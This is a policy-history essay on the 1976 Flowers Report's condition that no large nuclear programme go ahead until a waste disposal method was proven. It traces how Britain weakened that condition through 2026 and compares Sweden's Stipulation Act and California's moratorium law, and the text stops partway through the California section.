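# The 1976 Flowers Report on nuclear waste as a precedent for conditional technology approval

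## What the Flowers Report recommended and how it worded the condition

*Nuclear Power and the Environment* is the sixth report of the UK Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing group of outside experts who advised the British government. Published on 22 September 1976, it is usually called the Flowers Report after the Commission's chairman, the physicist Sir Brian Flowers. Its best-known recommendation, the waste condition, was that Britain should make "no commitment to a large programme" of fission reactors before someone had demonstrated "beyond reasonable doubt that a method exists" for keeping long-lived, highly radioactive waste safely contained "for the indefinite future". Peter Rost, a Conservative MP, read the full sentence in Parliament as recommendation 27 (Hansard, 1976).

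The Flowers Report recommended a form of conditional approval, in which a government withholds permission for a technology, or for its expansion, until someone has shown that a stated safety problem is solved. Legislators could write a similar rule for other technologies, including advanced AI.

The Commission could only advise ministers. Its remit covered pollution at home and abroad, the adequacy of research, and "future possibilities of danger to the environment". Lord Sherfield told the House of Lords that all fifteen members who took part in the inquiry had signed the report (Hansard). The waste condition was hard to dismiss as the work of opponents of nuclear power, because Flowers was a nuclear physicist and remained a member of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that developed Britain's reactors. Baroness White, who sat on the Commission, said the report had set him at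 odds with some of his colleagues there.

### Waste, reprocessing and fast reactors

*The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978) explains the technical background. Parker was the judge who led a public inquiry into a new plant at Windscale, the nuclear site in Cumbria. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, or fission products, are intensely radioactive. Some of the uranium absorbs neutrons instead of splitting and turns into plutonium and other heavy elements, the actinides. Fuel that leaves the reactor is still about 97 per cent uranium, with up to 1 per cent plutonium and 2 to 3 per cent fission products and other actinides. Most of the fission products decay to harmless levels within a few hundred years, but the actinides take far longer.

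Reprocessing chemically separates uranium and plutonium from spent fuel for possible reuse. What remains is high-level waste, a hot liquid that British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned fuel company, kept in cooled and shielded tanks at Windscale. BNFL planned to turn the liquid into glass blocks (vitrification), then put the blocks deep in stable rock (geological disposal) or on or under the deep ocean floor. Work on vitrification had begun in the late 1950s, but in 1978 BNFL still did not expect a full-scale demonstration plant until the mid to late 1980s.

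A fast reactor runs on plutonium together with the uranium that ordinary reactors cannot use, and it can produce more plutonium than it burns. Parker estimated that the uranium needed to fuel five ordinary British reactors for ten years might fuel fast reactors of the same capacity for 600 years. Britain had a prototype at Dounreay in Scotland. Fast reactors are attractive to a country with no uranium of its own, but a fast-reactor programme depends on reprocessing, which yields high-level waste.

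The Commission was reacting to forecasts of growth that now look extraordinary. Lord Avebury, a Liberal, and Lord Aldington, chairman of the National Nuclear Corporation, quoted the main figures in the Lords on 22 December 1976. Aldington's speech is in Hansard (1976). Parker gives Britain's actual capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large power station.

| Scenario | Year | Nuclear capacity |
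|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity of the commercial stations | 1977 | 4.8 GW |
| Atomic Energy Authority programme | 1990 | 30 GW |
| Atomic Energy Authority programme | 2000 | 104 GW, including 33 GW of fast reactors |
| Atomic Energy Authority scenario | 2025 | 304 to 426 GW |
| The Commission's own alternative | 2025 | 80 GW |

The low end of the Authority's range for 2025 is more than five times the combined capacity of all power stations, including coal and oil, in England and Wales in 1977. The Commission reached 80 GW by assuming that electricity would take a smaller share of the energy market. Avebury complained that both sides had still assumed growth of 2 per cent a year for half a century, although Britain's consumption of primary fuels had fallen since 1973.

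### The argument behind the condition

*Findings on High-Level Radioactive Waste* (Edwards, 1996) reprints the paragraphs that give the Flowers Report's reasoning. Edwards compiled them for the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR), a campaign group, so the selection may favour alarming passages. The wording of the waste condition, at least, matches what Rost read out in the Commons.

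The Commission assumed in paragraph 178 that the waste would stay dangerous, and need isolation from living things, for hundreds of thousands of years. In paragraph 179 it acknowledged the widespread concern about leaving such a legacy to remote descendants, but thought that "some continuity must be assumed in human affairs and institutions", including the ability of later generations to keep the waste contained. It mentioned the American physicist Alvin Weinberg's idea of a "nuclear priesthood", a self-perpetuating elite that would guard society from nuclear hazards over the centuries, mainly to show how anxious some responsible people had become.

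In paragraph 181, the Commission called it "irresponsible and morally wrong" to expand fission power enormously, and leave later generations to live with the results, without proof that at least one method of isolating the waste exists. On this view, Britain could leave its descendants some waste, as it already had, but it should have proof of such a method before producing much more.

The same paragraph begins, "We are confident that an acceptable solution will be found", so the Commission expected the waste condition to be met. The record of the organisations in charge seems to have kept it from relying on that confidence. Work on vitrification had made no progress for much of the 1960s (paragraph 381). Neither the Authority nor BNFL had shown any sign of thinking the search for final disposal "at all pressing" (paragraph 391), although both planned programmes that would produce much more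 waste. In paragraph 427, which White read to the Lords, the Commission called the whole picture "disquieting" and found that government departments also had too little appreciation of long-term needs. Even Lord Hinton, a pioneer of Britain's civil reactors who disliked much of the report, agreed that the atomic energy organisations had been dilatory about disposal.

### The condition, part by part

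Under the waste condition, a government withholds a commitment, but it can still run its existing stations, reprocess their fuel, do research and order new stations in small numbers. The Commission did not want Britain to give up fission. In Hansard (1977), Peter Shore, the Environment Secretary, reminded the Commons that the Commission had thought abandonment neither wise nor justified. Kenneth Marks, a junior minister, had already pointed out that the Commission did not rule out "an initial use of the fast reactor".

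The Flowers Report gives no figure for a "large" nuclear programme. Flowers came closest to giving one in a talk to the British Nuclear Energy Society on 2 December 1976, parts of which peers quoted later that month. By Aldington's account, he wanted to keep the nuclear industry alive "at the lowest level that is viable", which he defined as an order for one ordinary station every two to three years. At about 1.3 GW a station, that pace would add some 10 to 15 GW by 2000, compared with the 104 GW in the Authority's programme. The threshold for "large" lies somewhere between those two figures. The Commission's own figure of 80 GW for 2025 is hard to classify because it was about a quarter of the official figure, or less, but some seventeen times what Britain had. A minister who wanted 40 GW could have argued either that the condition applied or that it did not.

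The condition requires proof that a disposal method exists. It does not explicitly require anyone to open a repository, choose a site or bury any vitrified waste. Elsewhere in its conclusions, the Commission named two reasonable options for permanent disposal, geological formations on land and below the ocean bed, and complained that nobody had studied either enough or shown it to be feasible. This suggests that feasibility was the test. But "demonstrated" can also mean built and tried, and the recommendation does not settle whether a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would be enough or whether a trial burial was also needed. A trial alone could not be sufficient proof, because no experiment can run for a hundred thousand years.

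The waste condition also doesn't require that a method, once found, be used. White told the Lords that scientists might find all the answers, "but you cannot ensure that they will be applied". A government could fully satisfy the condition, build the reactors, and still leave the waste in its tanks.

The Commission borrowed "beyond reasonable doubt" from English criminal trials, where it is a high standard of proof, though short of certainty. A trial also has a jury, rules of evidence and a past event to decide about, and the Commission's condition had none of these. Sherfield, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, objected that opponents of nuclear energy wanted 100 per cent proof of safety before any further work, "which is impossible", so that the question became one of judgment. This may have been a fair complaint about some campaigners, but it doesn't apply to the waste condition,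 because the Commission asked for less than complete proof and was content for work to continue in the meantime. Sherfield was still right that the question is one of judgment, since somebody has to decide which doubts about the distant future are reasonable.

Two MPs who liked the report soon changed its standard, apparently without noticing. In October Nigel Forman asked for a period of "intelligent delay" in which the industry could satisfy the Commission's requirements "beyond doubt" (Hansard, 1976). He dropped the word "reasonable", which made the standard stricter than the Commission's. In December Rost read the Commission's sentence out correctly, but then asked whether Britain should wait until it had solved the waste problem or was at least "within reach of solving" it, which is a much looser standard.

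The recommendation does not specify who would decide whether Britain had met the condition. The Commission did propose making the Environment Secretary responsible for waste strategy, with help from an advisory committee, and creating a new corporation to carry out disposal. Any of these might have made that decision. Part of the reasoning for the proposals, White explained, was that waste would come second while the same organisations both produced energy and disposed of waste.

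The condition also has no date, so nobody could say that the industry had run out of time, and nobody had to report on progress by a given year. These gaps were not hard to fill. Edwards records that a provincial commission in Ontario endorsed nearly the same sentence in 1978 with a threshold of 20,000 megawatts, and proposed a reassessment if progress was inadequate by about 1985.

### The condition on public understanding

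Waste was only one of the Commission's reasons for caution. In recommendations 44 to 46, it advised against relying on plutonium if there was any reasonable alternative, wanted Britain to postpone a "plutonium economy" for as long as possible, and asked for more support for other energy sources. Rost put public research spending on nuclear power at about £80 million a year, compared with about £1 million for sources such as solar and wave power.

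In paragraph 535 the Commission attached a separate condition to the same commitment. There should be no large programme until the country had weighed the issues "in the light of wide public understanding". The reasons, in the passages reprinted in CCNR's *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, concern theft, home-made bombs, and the surveillance a democracy might need to prevent both, and have little to do with disposal. In the Commission's view, a government could therefore prove a disposal method beyond any doubt and still not be entitled to launch a large programme.

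In paragraph 512 the Commission also worried about a "gradual, step by step progression" towards dependence on nuclear power, with everyone tacitly accepting it as inevitable while the other options closed. This is a weakness of any rule that applies to a commitment, because a country that orders one station at a time may never make a single decision to commit itself. The Department of Energy had told the Commission that there were reasonable prospects of overcoming the safety and environmental problems, and that if this failed the country would turn to other fuels or use less energy. The Commission replied in paragraph 521 that under such a policy people might recognise the dangers only when it was too late to avoid them.

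As a remedy, the Commission proposed that the advocates of nuclear development prepare much of the evidence for a public document, issued first in draft. The document would have to follow the programme through "to the furthest point to which our current knowledge can attain", well beyond its early stages. Other people would comment, someone independent would assess the whole, and the decision would then be made "by explicit political process". The Commission admitted that it had not looked closely at the difficulties. It gave no test for when public understanding was wide enough, not even a standard of proof borrowed from elsewhere.

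### Objections in Parliament

Readers disagreed at once about what the Commission had recommended. When Forman put the case for delay, Tony Benn, the Energy Secretary, answered that it was an argument "that emerges from one reading of the report". Sherfield thought the report contained quotations to support almost any point of view. White replied by quoting three of its verdicts, on security, waste and energy strategy, all unfavourable to the official position. Lord Zuckerman, a former government scientific adviser, was not persuaded. He agreed with the newspapers that the report meant "all things to all men", and said its overwhelming impression was that nuclear power was too dangerous. White was more convincing about what the Commission thought of officials, but her three quotations do little to show what a government would have to do to satisfy the Commission.

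Defenders of the industry kept pointing to its safety record, and the Prime Minister had written to a constituent that security measures were adequate, a view he said the Commission shared. In her other answer, White told the Lords that this "entirely misses the point", because the Commission was looking some fifty years ahead, to a country full of fast reactors, and most of what it wrote had to be read in that light. Her answer depends heavily on the forecasts, as Aldington saw. He did not believe that the Authority's programme was "either possible or probable", and he argued that if the Commission was wrong about the programme, it was also wrong about how soon the problems had to be solved. That is a good argument against hurry but a weaker one against a conditional rule, which requires very little if the large programme never comes.

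Hinton and the chemist Lord Wynne-Jones challenged the moral premise. Hinton said people had put up with exploding boilers and failing dams because they wanted heat, light and water. He expected a world energy gap around the end of the century and thought the Commission had not properly weighed the risk of accidents against a sudden fall in living standards. Wynne-Jones argued that holding back fast reactors would spare later generations one evil but condemn them to another, "the one being uncertain, the other being dead certain". The Bishop of Durham replied that boiler explosions do not have effects that last for thousands of years. "Dead certain" was also too strong a description of the energy gap. Aldington himself saw no need to order a large nuclear programme before 1984 at the earliest, and Avebury noted that there had been no orders for turbo-generators for three years. Britain could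 wait in 1976 without much harm, though Wynne-Jones would have had a much stronger case in a country short of power.

Rost had asked whether the government accepted the waste condition, and said that comments from the Authority and BNFL implied that they did not. Marks did not answer the question on 20 December. He said that ministers were studying the report and promised that "decisions on options will be taken progressively", with due regard to the environment, which is close to the step-by-step path that the Commission had warned about. The government replied formally in May 1977, when Shore told the Commons that it accepted most of the Commission's specific recommendations.

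## What Britain did with the condition from 1977 to 2026

### The reply of May 1977

The government published its formal reply, a White Paper numbered Cmnd 6820, on 27 May 1977. Shore's statement that day gives the main terms (Hansard, 1977). Ministers accepted that waste problems "must be dealt with before any large additional nuclear programme is undertaken". This wording resembled the waste condition but dropped its standard of proof. Shore did not define "dealt with", so a minister could apply the phrase to a problem once there was a policy for it. The requirement also took effect later, because a government commits itself to a programme some time before undertaking it, and the word "additional" excluded whatever Britain already had. A strict reader could still find the new version tougher in one respect, since waste sitting in a tank has not been dealt with, even if a method for burying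 it exists.

Shore told the Commons that the decisions ministers would soon have to make on the next ordinary reactors, and then on the fast reactor, "would not involve any commitment" to a large additional programme. This exempted the next orders from the condition before anyone had placed them. He said the eventual size of the programme would emerge from "decisions taken progressively over the years", which was the path the Commission had warned about. Christopher Price, a Labour MP, asked him to promise that the government would make it clear when it was about to take an irrevocable decision. Shore said he had "no intention of just drifting", but he did not make that promise.

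The administrative changes were more definite. Shore and the Scottish and Welsh Secretaries took over civil waste policy from energy ministers. They also took control of the waste part of the Atomic Energy Authority's research budget and set up an advisory committee to report to Parliament every year. They postponed a decision on the disposal corporation the Commission had wanted, and in 1981 a junior minister was still telling MPs that "no decision has yet been taken" on the form of any new organisation (Hansard, *Nuclear waste disposal corporation*). In 1982 the nuclear industry set up its own disposal body, Nirex, which put the producers of the waste in charge of disposing of it. The Commission had hoped to end that arrangement.

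The Windscale inquiry opened less than three weeks after Shore's statement. BNFL wanted to build a new reprocessing plant, THORP, which would add to the stock of high-level waste. Parker posed three questions: whether Britain should reprocess this fuel, whether it should do so at Windscale, and whether the plant should be big enough to take foreign fuel. None was about whether anyone had demonstrated a disposal method, though some objectors answered "Not yet" or "Yes but subject to preconditions". Parker found in BNFL's favour. The company took another decade to start building, and the plant closed in 2018.

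### Reactor orders and the end of drilling

In January 1978 ministers approved two more British-designed advanced gas-cooled reactor stations. Under Shore's ruling, nobody had to show anything about waste disposal first.

The Conservatives, who took office in 1979, wanted more nuclear stations. In October David Howell, the Energy Secretary, said that "continuing nuclear orders will be needed" and that the government would take account of the Flowers Report in its policy (Hansard (1979)). Two months later he announced a programme of about 15 GW, roughly one station a year for ten years from 1982. This was at least twice the pace of one every two to three years that Flowers had thought enough to keep the industry alive. Of the plans Britain made in the twenty years after the report, this one is the strongest candidate for the "large programme" the report referred to. But Howell's statement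 did not bind the government to follow the report, and he set no waste test for the programme to pass.

Meanwhile, in December 1981, ministers ended the test drilling for high-level waste, which might have satisfied the Commission but which local councils had resisted. The 1982 White Paper *Radioactive waste management* recommended "properly controlled storage" for some wastes for the time being. There was a technical case for storage, because high-level waste gives off so much heat that it has to cool for about fifty years before burial. But drilling was the obvious way to find out whether burial was feasible, and Britain did not look for a high-level waste site again for more than 25 years.

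Britain built only one of Howell's ten or so stations, Sizewell B in Suffolk. Ministers approved it in 1987 after a long public inquiry, and it opened in 1995. A single station is hardly a large programme, so the 1977 test did not apply to it either.

Nirex struggled to find places to bury the less radioactive kinds of waste. In 1986 the government named four possible sites for shallow burial, then dropped all four just before the 1987 election. A parliamentary committee, quoted in Hansard (1988), said it had expected to find a policy but found "confusion", with "bold announcements" of new sites followed by withdrawals. Nirex next planned an underground rock laboratory near Sellafield, as the Windscale site was by then called. Cumbria County Council refused permission, and in March 1997, after a five-month inquiry, the Environment Secretary upheld the refusal. POST, Parliament's science office,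 wrote that the search for a disposal route had "stopped dead in its tracks". Even if Nirex had succeeded, the waste condition would have remained unmet on a strict reading, because Nirex was planning for intermediate-level waste and not the hottest material.

### From "to be resolved" to "will exist"

The 2003 energy White Paper came closest to a real waste test. Tony Blair's government declined to support new reactors because their economics were unattractive and there were "important issues of nuclear waste to be resolved". It set no standard of proof and did not say who would decide whether the issues had been resolved. Elliot Morley, the minister responsible, went further and told a Lords committee that settling the waste question was a "pre-requisite" for deciding the future of nuclear power. This was stricter than the Flowers Report in that it applied to any new station, not just a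 large programme.

To settle the question, ministers created the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) and told it to start from scratch. Several peers were furious. Lord Oxburgh, who chaired the Lords committee, complained that CoRWM had to ignore an enormous amount of existing work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, his committee's report noted that almost thirty unfruitful years had passed since the Royal Commission stressed the problem.

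In 2006, CoRWM reported that geological disposal was "the best available approach" within "the present state of knowledge". This ranked burial above the alternatives but did not establish that it was safe beyond reasonable doubt. The advice covered only waste that already existed or that Britain could no longer avoid producing. It was not "either a red or green light" for new stations, whose waste would need "a quite separate process" because choosing to produce more waste raises a different ethical question.

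Without waiting for a separate process, the Department for Business, Enterprise & Regulatory Reform invited companies to build new stations in *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008). Before giving consent, ministers would need to be satisfied that effective arrangements "exist or will exist" to manage and dispose of the waste. They cited CoRWM in support but left out the limit it had placed on its own advice. Four of CoRWM's original members later wrote to the government to object.

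In the 2011 nuclear policy statement, EN-6, ministers said they were satisfied that effective arrangements for waste from new stations "will exist", so the planning authorities did not need to consider the question for each station. Three councils near Sellafield had volunteered to consider hosting a repository, but in January 2013 Cumbria County Council voted the plan down, which left the country without a candidate site. In March ministers still gave planning consent to Hinkley Point C, a 3.2 GW station in Somerset. They had relied on a prediction, and it is hard to see what evidence would have changed it if the loss of every candidate site did not.

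The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2025) replaced EN-6 with EN-7 on 18 December 2025. Under the UK government's draft of EN-7 (2025), the minister who decides on a new station "should solely consider" interim storage at the site, and "should assume that regulatory regimes will operate effectively". Final disposal is a matter for the regulators. The applicant has to show them that the waste would be suitable for the planned repository and can be stored safely until the repository is ready, but nobody in this process has to consider whether the repository will be built.

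| Year | What had to be true of the waste | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | "demonstrated beyond reasonable doubt that a method exists" | Commitment to a large programme |
| 1977 | Problems "dealt with" | Start of a large additional programme |
| 2003 | "important issues of nuclear waste to be resolved" | Support for any new station, along with better economics |
| 2008 | Effective arrangements "exist or will exist" | Consent for each station |
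| 2011 | Effective arrangements "will exist" | Consent for each station, with the answer given in advance |
| 2025 (draft) | "can be managed within the planned UK geological disposal facility" | Permits and site licence for each station |

### The repository and Sizewell C in 2026

The search for a site restarted in 2018, again with volunteers, and is not going well. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) puts the opening in the 2050s and the cost at £20 billion to £53 billion in 2017–18 prices, compared with an earlier official estimate of £12 billion. In 2025 the Treasury's infrastructure authority rated the project red, meaning that successful delivery appears unachievable. Lincolnshire County Council has withdrawn, which leaves only west Cumbria. Two areas there, Mid Copeland and South Copeland, are still in the process, and three others have dropped out, according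 to *Special investigation* (nuclear-news, 2026). *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July 2026 as local opposition grew. Whichever area the government prefers, the project must also pass a "test of public support" among the people who live there, which the Commission did not mention.

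Reactor building has gone ahead regardless. Sizewell C, another 3.2 GW station, got final approval in July 2025. The UK government's response to the consultation on EN-7 (2025) put the government's investment at £14.2 billion and called its plans "the biggest nuclear building programme in a generation". The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, lent the project a further £36.6 billion without considering long-term waste disposal, nuclear-news reports.

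It would be difficult to say whether the biggest programme in a generation is "large". Ministers say in the same document that their energy policy statements set no limit or target for low-carbon capacity, so there is no total to compare with a threshold. The step-by-step growth that the Commission feared has more or less become the official method with EN-7.

### Three dates for the same condition

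The date Britain met the waste condition depends on what "demonstrated" means. Sizewell C can serve as an example if we assume it belongs to a large programme.

If a credible method on paper is enough to meet the condition, Britain had met it by about 2005, and Sizewell C could go ahead. The best support for this reading comes from Flowers himself, by then a peer. He told the Lords that safe disposal underground had been "demonstrated beyond reasonable doubt in other countries, especially Finland" (Hansard, 2005), though no country had permanently buried any spent fuel at the time. He said that no experiment can run for long enough, so one has to rely on tests of the rock and "extensive mathematical modelling", and that this was what the Commission had meant. His account is strong evidence that a safety case could satisfy the condition, although he gave it twenty-nine years after the report,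 in a speech calling for new reactors. CoRWM's 2006 advice supports almost the same date for meeting the condition, but only for old waste.

If the condition requires a chosen site, Britain has not met it. Official plans allow about ten years to build the first vaults, so the government would have to choose a site in the 2040s for a repository to open in the 2050s. Under this reading of the condition, Sizewell C would have had to wait at least fifteen years.

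If the condition requires a working repository, it can be met in the 2050s at the earliest. The repository would take old waste first, and Cavanagh (2026), in *Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues*, reports that this could last until 2150. The fuel planned for Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C will come out hotter than ordinary spent fuel and may need to cool for up to 140 years. Requiring waste from these stations to be underground before approving more would therefore delay approval until well into the next century.

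The first two readings are at least thirty-five years apart, and a minister and an objector could each accurately quote the Commission's sentence to support their own reading.

### Is interim storage enough?

Flowers changed his view of the condition. In *Setting out a UK disposal strategy*, an article he wrote for Nuclear Engineering International in about 1999, he expected climate change to revive demand for nuclear power. He thought Britain would then be under great pressure to show that it could dispose of the waste, and that the condition "may become the determining factor". He expected the first burial to be at least 25 years away, and more likely 50. By 2005 he was urging the government not to be "entrapped by a well intentioned recommendation" that was "no longer appropriate".

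One of his reasons was that the programme had shrunk to replacing old stations, but in that case the condition did not apply and did not need to be retired. He also noted that newer reactors produced less waste and that BNFL was now turning its liquid waste into glass, which makes disposal easier but does not prove that it is safe. The progress abroad does bear on whether the condition had been met. His last reason was that global warming had become a much more serious danger than the remaining doubts about disposal. That may well be right, but it is an argument for building even if the condition has not been met.

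Lord Tombs, who had led an earlier Lords inquiry into nuclear waste, argued in the same debate that Britain had stored most of its waste successfully for fifty years, that other countries had adopted a technical solution, and that the old waste needed permanent disposal whether or not anyone built new stations. On this practical view, little is lost by building new stations before burying the waste. The position is reasonable, and British governments have in effect held it since 2008.

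Flowers had given much of the reply himself in 1999. Surface stores need expensive replacement after about fifty years, and he thought it "increasingly dubious" to predict that they would be safe a century or more ahead, given "the volatility of human civilisation". The condition also requires containment "for the indefinite future", which a temporary store cannot provide. Safe storage is a good reason not to rush burial, but it does not show that the condition has been met. To show that, the defenders have to rely on the foreign repositories.

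### Did the condition hold back building?

The condition probably did not reduce nuclear construction by much. Between 1976 and 1995 Britain ordered and completed three stations, with about 3.7 GW between them, and money was the main reason it did not build more. Preparations to privatise the electricity industry in 1990 revealed that running the older reactors cost twice the expected wholesale price of electricity. Private investors would not take on the risk of building new ones, and plans to follow Sizewell B with at least three more stations lapsed. The 1976 demand forecasts had long since proved wrong, and by the late 1980s the government had largely given up on fast reactors, the prospect that had most worried the Commission.

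The period after 2008 is better evidence of whether the waste condition was the main obstacle to new nuclear plants. By then ministers had weakened the waste test so much that they could pass it whenever they chose, and they projected 16 GW of new nuclear capacity by 2025. None of it was running by that date, when Hinkley Point C was under construction and Sizewell C had only just secured its funding. If the waste condition had been the main obstacle, weakening it should have led to more construction than this.

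The exception was 2003 to 2008, when ministers cited waste as a reason to hold back on new nuclear plants. But they cited cost first, and British Energy, the privatised company that owned the newer reactors, had collapsed financially in 2002. The condition may have delayed a decision by five years at most, at a time when few investors were likely to come forward.

The condition seems to have had more effect on how Britain dealt with waste. Flowers told the Lords in 2005 that there had been "no other way to force" the industry to take disposal seriously. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority is the state body that cleans up old nuclear sites. In its piece *In her own words*, its chief scientific adviser also credits the Flowers Report with making waste a serious issue.

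But tying reactors to disposal also gave some people a reason to want the waste problem left unsolved. Oxburgh suspected this of opponents of nuclear power, since unsolved waste kept new stations away, and Tombs suspected some ministers of using delay to avoid discussing new stations at all. The link also did damage in Cumbria and Lincolnshire, where critics could describe a repository as a way to make room for more waste once the government had started promoting new reactors. Officials then found it harder to present the repository as a duty to clean up existing waste.

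## How similar conditions worked when other governments adopted them

### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Sweden put a waste condition into law seven months after the Flowers Report appeared. Thorbjörn Fälldin's Centre Party had promised in the 1976 election campaign to stop the expansion of nuclear power, but it took office with Liberal and Conservative partners who wanted more. *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (Elam and Sundqvist, 2007) describes the law as a way to handle this conflict inside the government. Presumably each side expected the condition to work in its favour.

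Sweden's parliament passed the Stipulation Act in April 1977. If a reactor's owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976, the act barred the owner from loading fuel without special permission from the government. To get permission, according to the unofficial translation in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), an owner with a reprocessing contract had to show "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the resulting high-level waste could be achieved. An owner without a contract had to show the same for the spent fuel.

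On paper, the Act was stricter than the British condition. "Absolutely safe" is a higher standard than "beyond reasonable doubt", and the word "where" seemed to rule out a method without a location. The Act also made the government responsible for deciding whether the condition had been met, and it applied to each reactor, which avoided arguments about what counted as a large programme.

But Parliament had already softened the standard. The committee that dealt with the bill remarked that the phrase, which can also be translated as "entirely safe", should not be read in a "Draconic sense". The Act itself did not include this qualification. Alf Larsson and two colleagues at Sweden's nuclear inspectorate mention the committee's remark in a footnote to their 1986 article *Radioactive waste management*.

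### What the industry offered as proof

Six reactors were running when the Act came into force, and four more were under construction. In December 1976, while the Act was still a bill, the four nuclear utilities had already set up a joint project called KBS, from the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety". Some 450 scientists and technicians worked on it for nine months and produced more than sixty technical reports, according to Elam and Sundqvist. The main study, KBS-1, came out in December 1977.

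KBS-1 assumed that a foreign plant would reprocess the fuel and return the waste as glass in steel cylinders, which would cool in a store for about thirty years. Workers would then enclose each cylinder in 100 millimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium, lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 500 metres down, and pack the space around it with sand and bentonite, a clay that lets little water through. The safety case relied on several barriers, one inside another. KBS expected the titanium to last at least 1,000 years and the lead another 500, but counted on only 1,000 years from the two together. After that, groundwater could reach the glass, and tests suggested that flowing water would take 3,000 years to dissolve one millimetre of it.

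Nobody had built such a repository, so the government had to judge a design and a set of calculations. To show where a repository could go, as the Act required, the Geological Survey of Sweden examined five sites and chose three for further study, with test holes down to about 500 metres. KBS stressed that this work was meant to satisfy the Act, not to find a site for the real repository. On this reading, an owner could name a place without proposing to bury waste there.

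The State Power Board used the study to apply for permission to fuel Ringhals 3, a reactor on the west coast. The application combined the KBS report with reprocessing contracts signed with a French company (Johansson and Steen, *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*, 1978).

### The geologists and the undrilled rock

The government sent KBS-1 to reviewers in Sweden and abroad, and on 5 October 1978 it refused permission for two reactors. It accepted the method and most of the conclusions, but ruled that the requirement to show where the waste would go had not been met, because nobody had shown that a large enough formation of suitable rock existed.

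Folkkampanjen's *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem* gives the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign's account of what happened next. The Conservative leader told a press conference that the new reactors were now 99 per cent ready to start. Centre Party members were furious with their leaders for accepting so much of the industry's case. The coalition broke up, and a Liberal minority government took over.

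The utilities drilled more holes at Sternö, on the south coast. The Nuclear Power Inspectorate had to judge the rock but admitted that it lacked the geological knowledge, so a group of eight geologists supervised the drilling. Seven of them concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The inspectorate's board, made up mostly of politicians, nevertheless ruled by a majority that the application satisfied the Act. It wrote that the "importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated" as long as the other barriers worked.

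The board then approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. KBS-1 required rock without fissures, and the test holes showed fissures everywhere else. Critics called the test holes the "political boreholes". Folkkampanjen is partisan, but *Model or Muddle?*, a later and also critical chapter on Swedish waste policy, explains the choice of rock the same way.

The board could argue that a repository with several barriers may be safe even if one of them is worse than its designers hoped. But KBS had counted on the canister for only 1,000 years, so after that the glass and clay would have had to make up for any weakness in the rock. The board needed a new analysis to show that they could, but it avoided asking for one by relying on the undrilled rock.

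The Liberal government formally approved KBS-1 in June 1979. Even Folkkampanjen concedes that this was, strictly speaking, legal, because the government had the right to decide what "safe" meant. The Act's sponsors had tried to turn a political dispute into a technical question, but the technical question became political too. Elam and Sundqvist describe politicians searching among divided scientists for the "right" expert.

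By this time the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, had led the Swedish parties to agree to a referendum. In March 1980, 58 per cent voted for options that allowed six more reactors to start. The vote probably did more than the board's ruling to decide whether Sweden would use those reactors. KBS-1 provided the evidence on waste for four of the six.

### Forty-five years from approval to construction

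In 1984 the Swedish government approved the last two reactors on the basis of KBS-3, a design for burying spent fuel in copper canisters without reprocessing it. A new Nuclear Activities Act replaced the Stipulation Act that year. Reactor owners no longer had to prove that they had a safe disposal method, but they had to present a research programme every three years.

According to Larsson and colleagues, the approvals meant that the KBS studies had shown the waste could be disposed of safely by the methods they described, but did not imply that Sweden would choose those methods. Nobody had yet made a binding decision on a method or a site. The inspectorate also wanted more research on how groundwater and radioactive material move through fractured rock, even though the government had already accepted a proof of absolute safety.

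The article predicted an application for a site around 2000, but the industry's waste company, SKB, did not submit one until March 2011. Local protests in the 1980s forced SKB to abandon its search for the best rock in the country, and in 1992 it began looking for volunteer municipalities instead. It studied eight, investigated two sites in detail and in 2009 chose Forsmark, which already had a nuclear power station. From 2007, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged SKB's claim that copper corrodes very slowly without oxygen. Their challenge put one of the main barriers in doubt more than twenty years after KBS-3 had won approval.

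The government eventually granted a permit in 2022. Lindahl's *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel*, a law firm's note on the permit, reports that the revised application met both the Nuclear Activities Act and the Environmental Code. SKB began construction in January 2025, more than forty-five years after KBS-1 was approved.

The Stipulation Act got the industry to work on disposal much faster than the British condition did, though it did little to keep reactors waiting until that work was finished. *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (1981), an American report, calls KBS a "crash study" but also notes that people considered KBS-1 the first comprehensive and coherent scheme for final disposal. Sweden is now building a version of that scheme, KBS-3, which Finland has also adopted. So when Flowers cited Finland in 2005 as proof that disposal was possible, he was relying partly on work that the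 Swedish law had prompted.

The six reactors that started on the basis of the KBS studies are the only ones Sweden still runs, and the country now wants more. *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar*, a Swedish government bill on licensing nuclear facilities, proposed that from 17 June 2026 ministers should consider whether a facility's advantages outweigh its drawbacks. Under such a test, the lack of a solution for nuclear waste could count against a reactor without blocking it.

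### California's ban

California passed its law in June 1976, three months before the Flowers Report. *Section 25524.2*, as reproduced by LegalFix, bars the state from permitting land use for a new nuclear plant, or certifying one, until its energy commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The commission must then report the finding to the state legislature, and either house can reject it. The law exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

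The commission looked for such a technology in 1978 and did not find one. That same year, San Diego's electricity company dropped Sundesert, a planned desert plant, after failing to win an exemption. In 2005 the commission reached the same conclusion about disposal.

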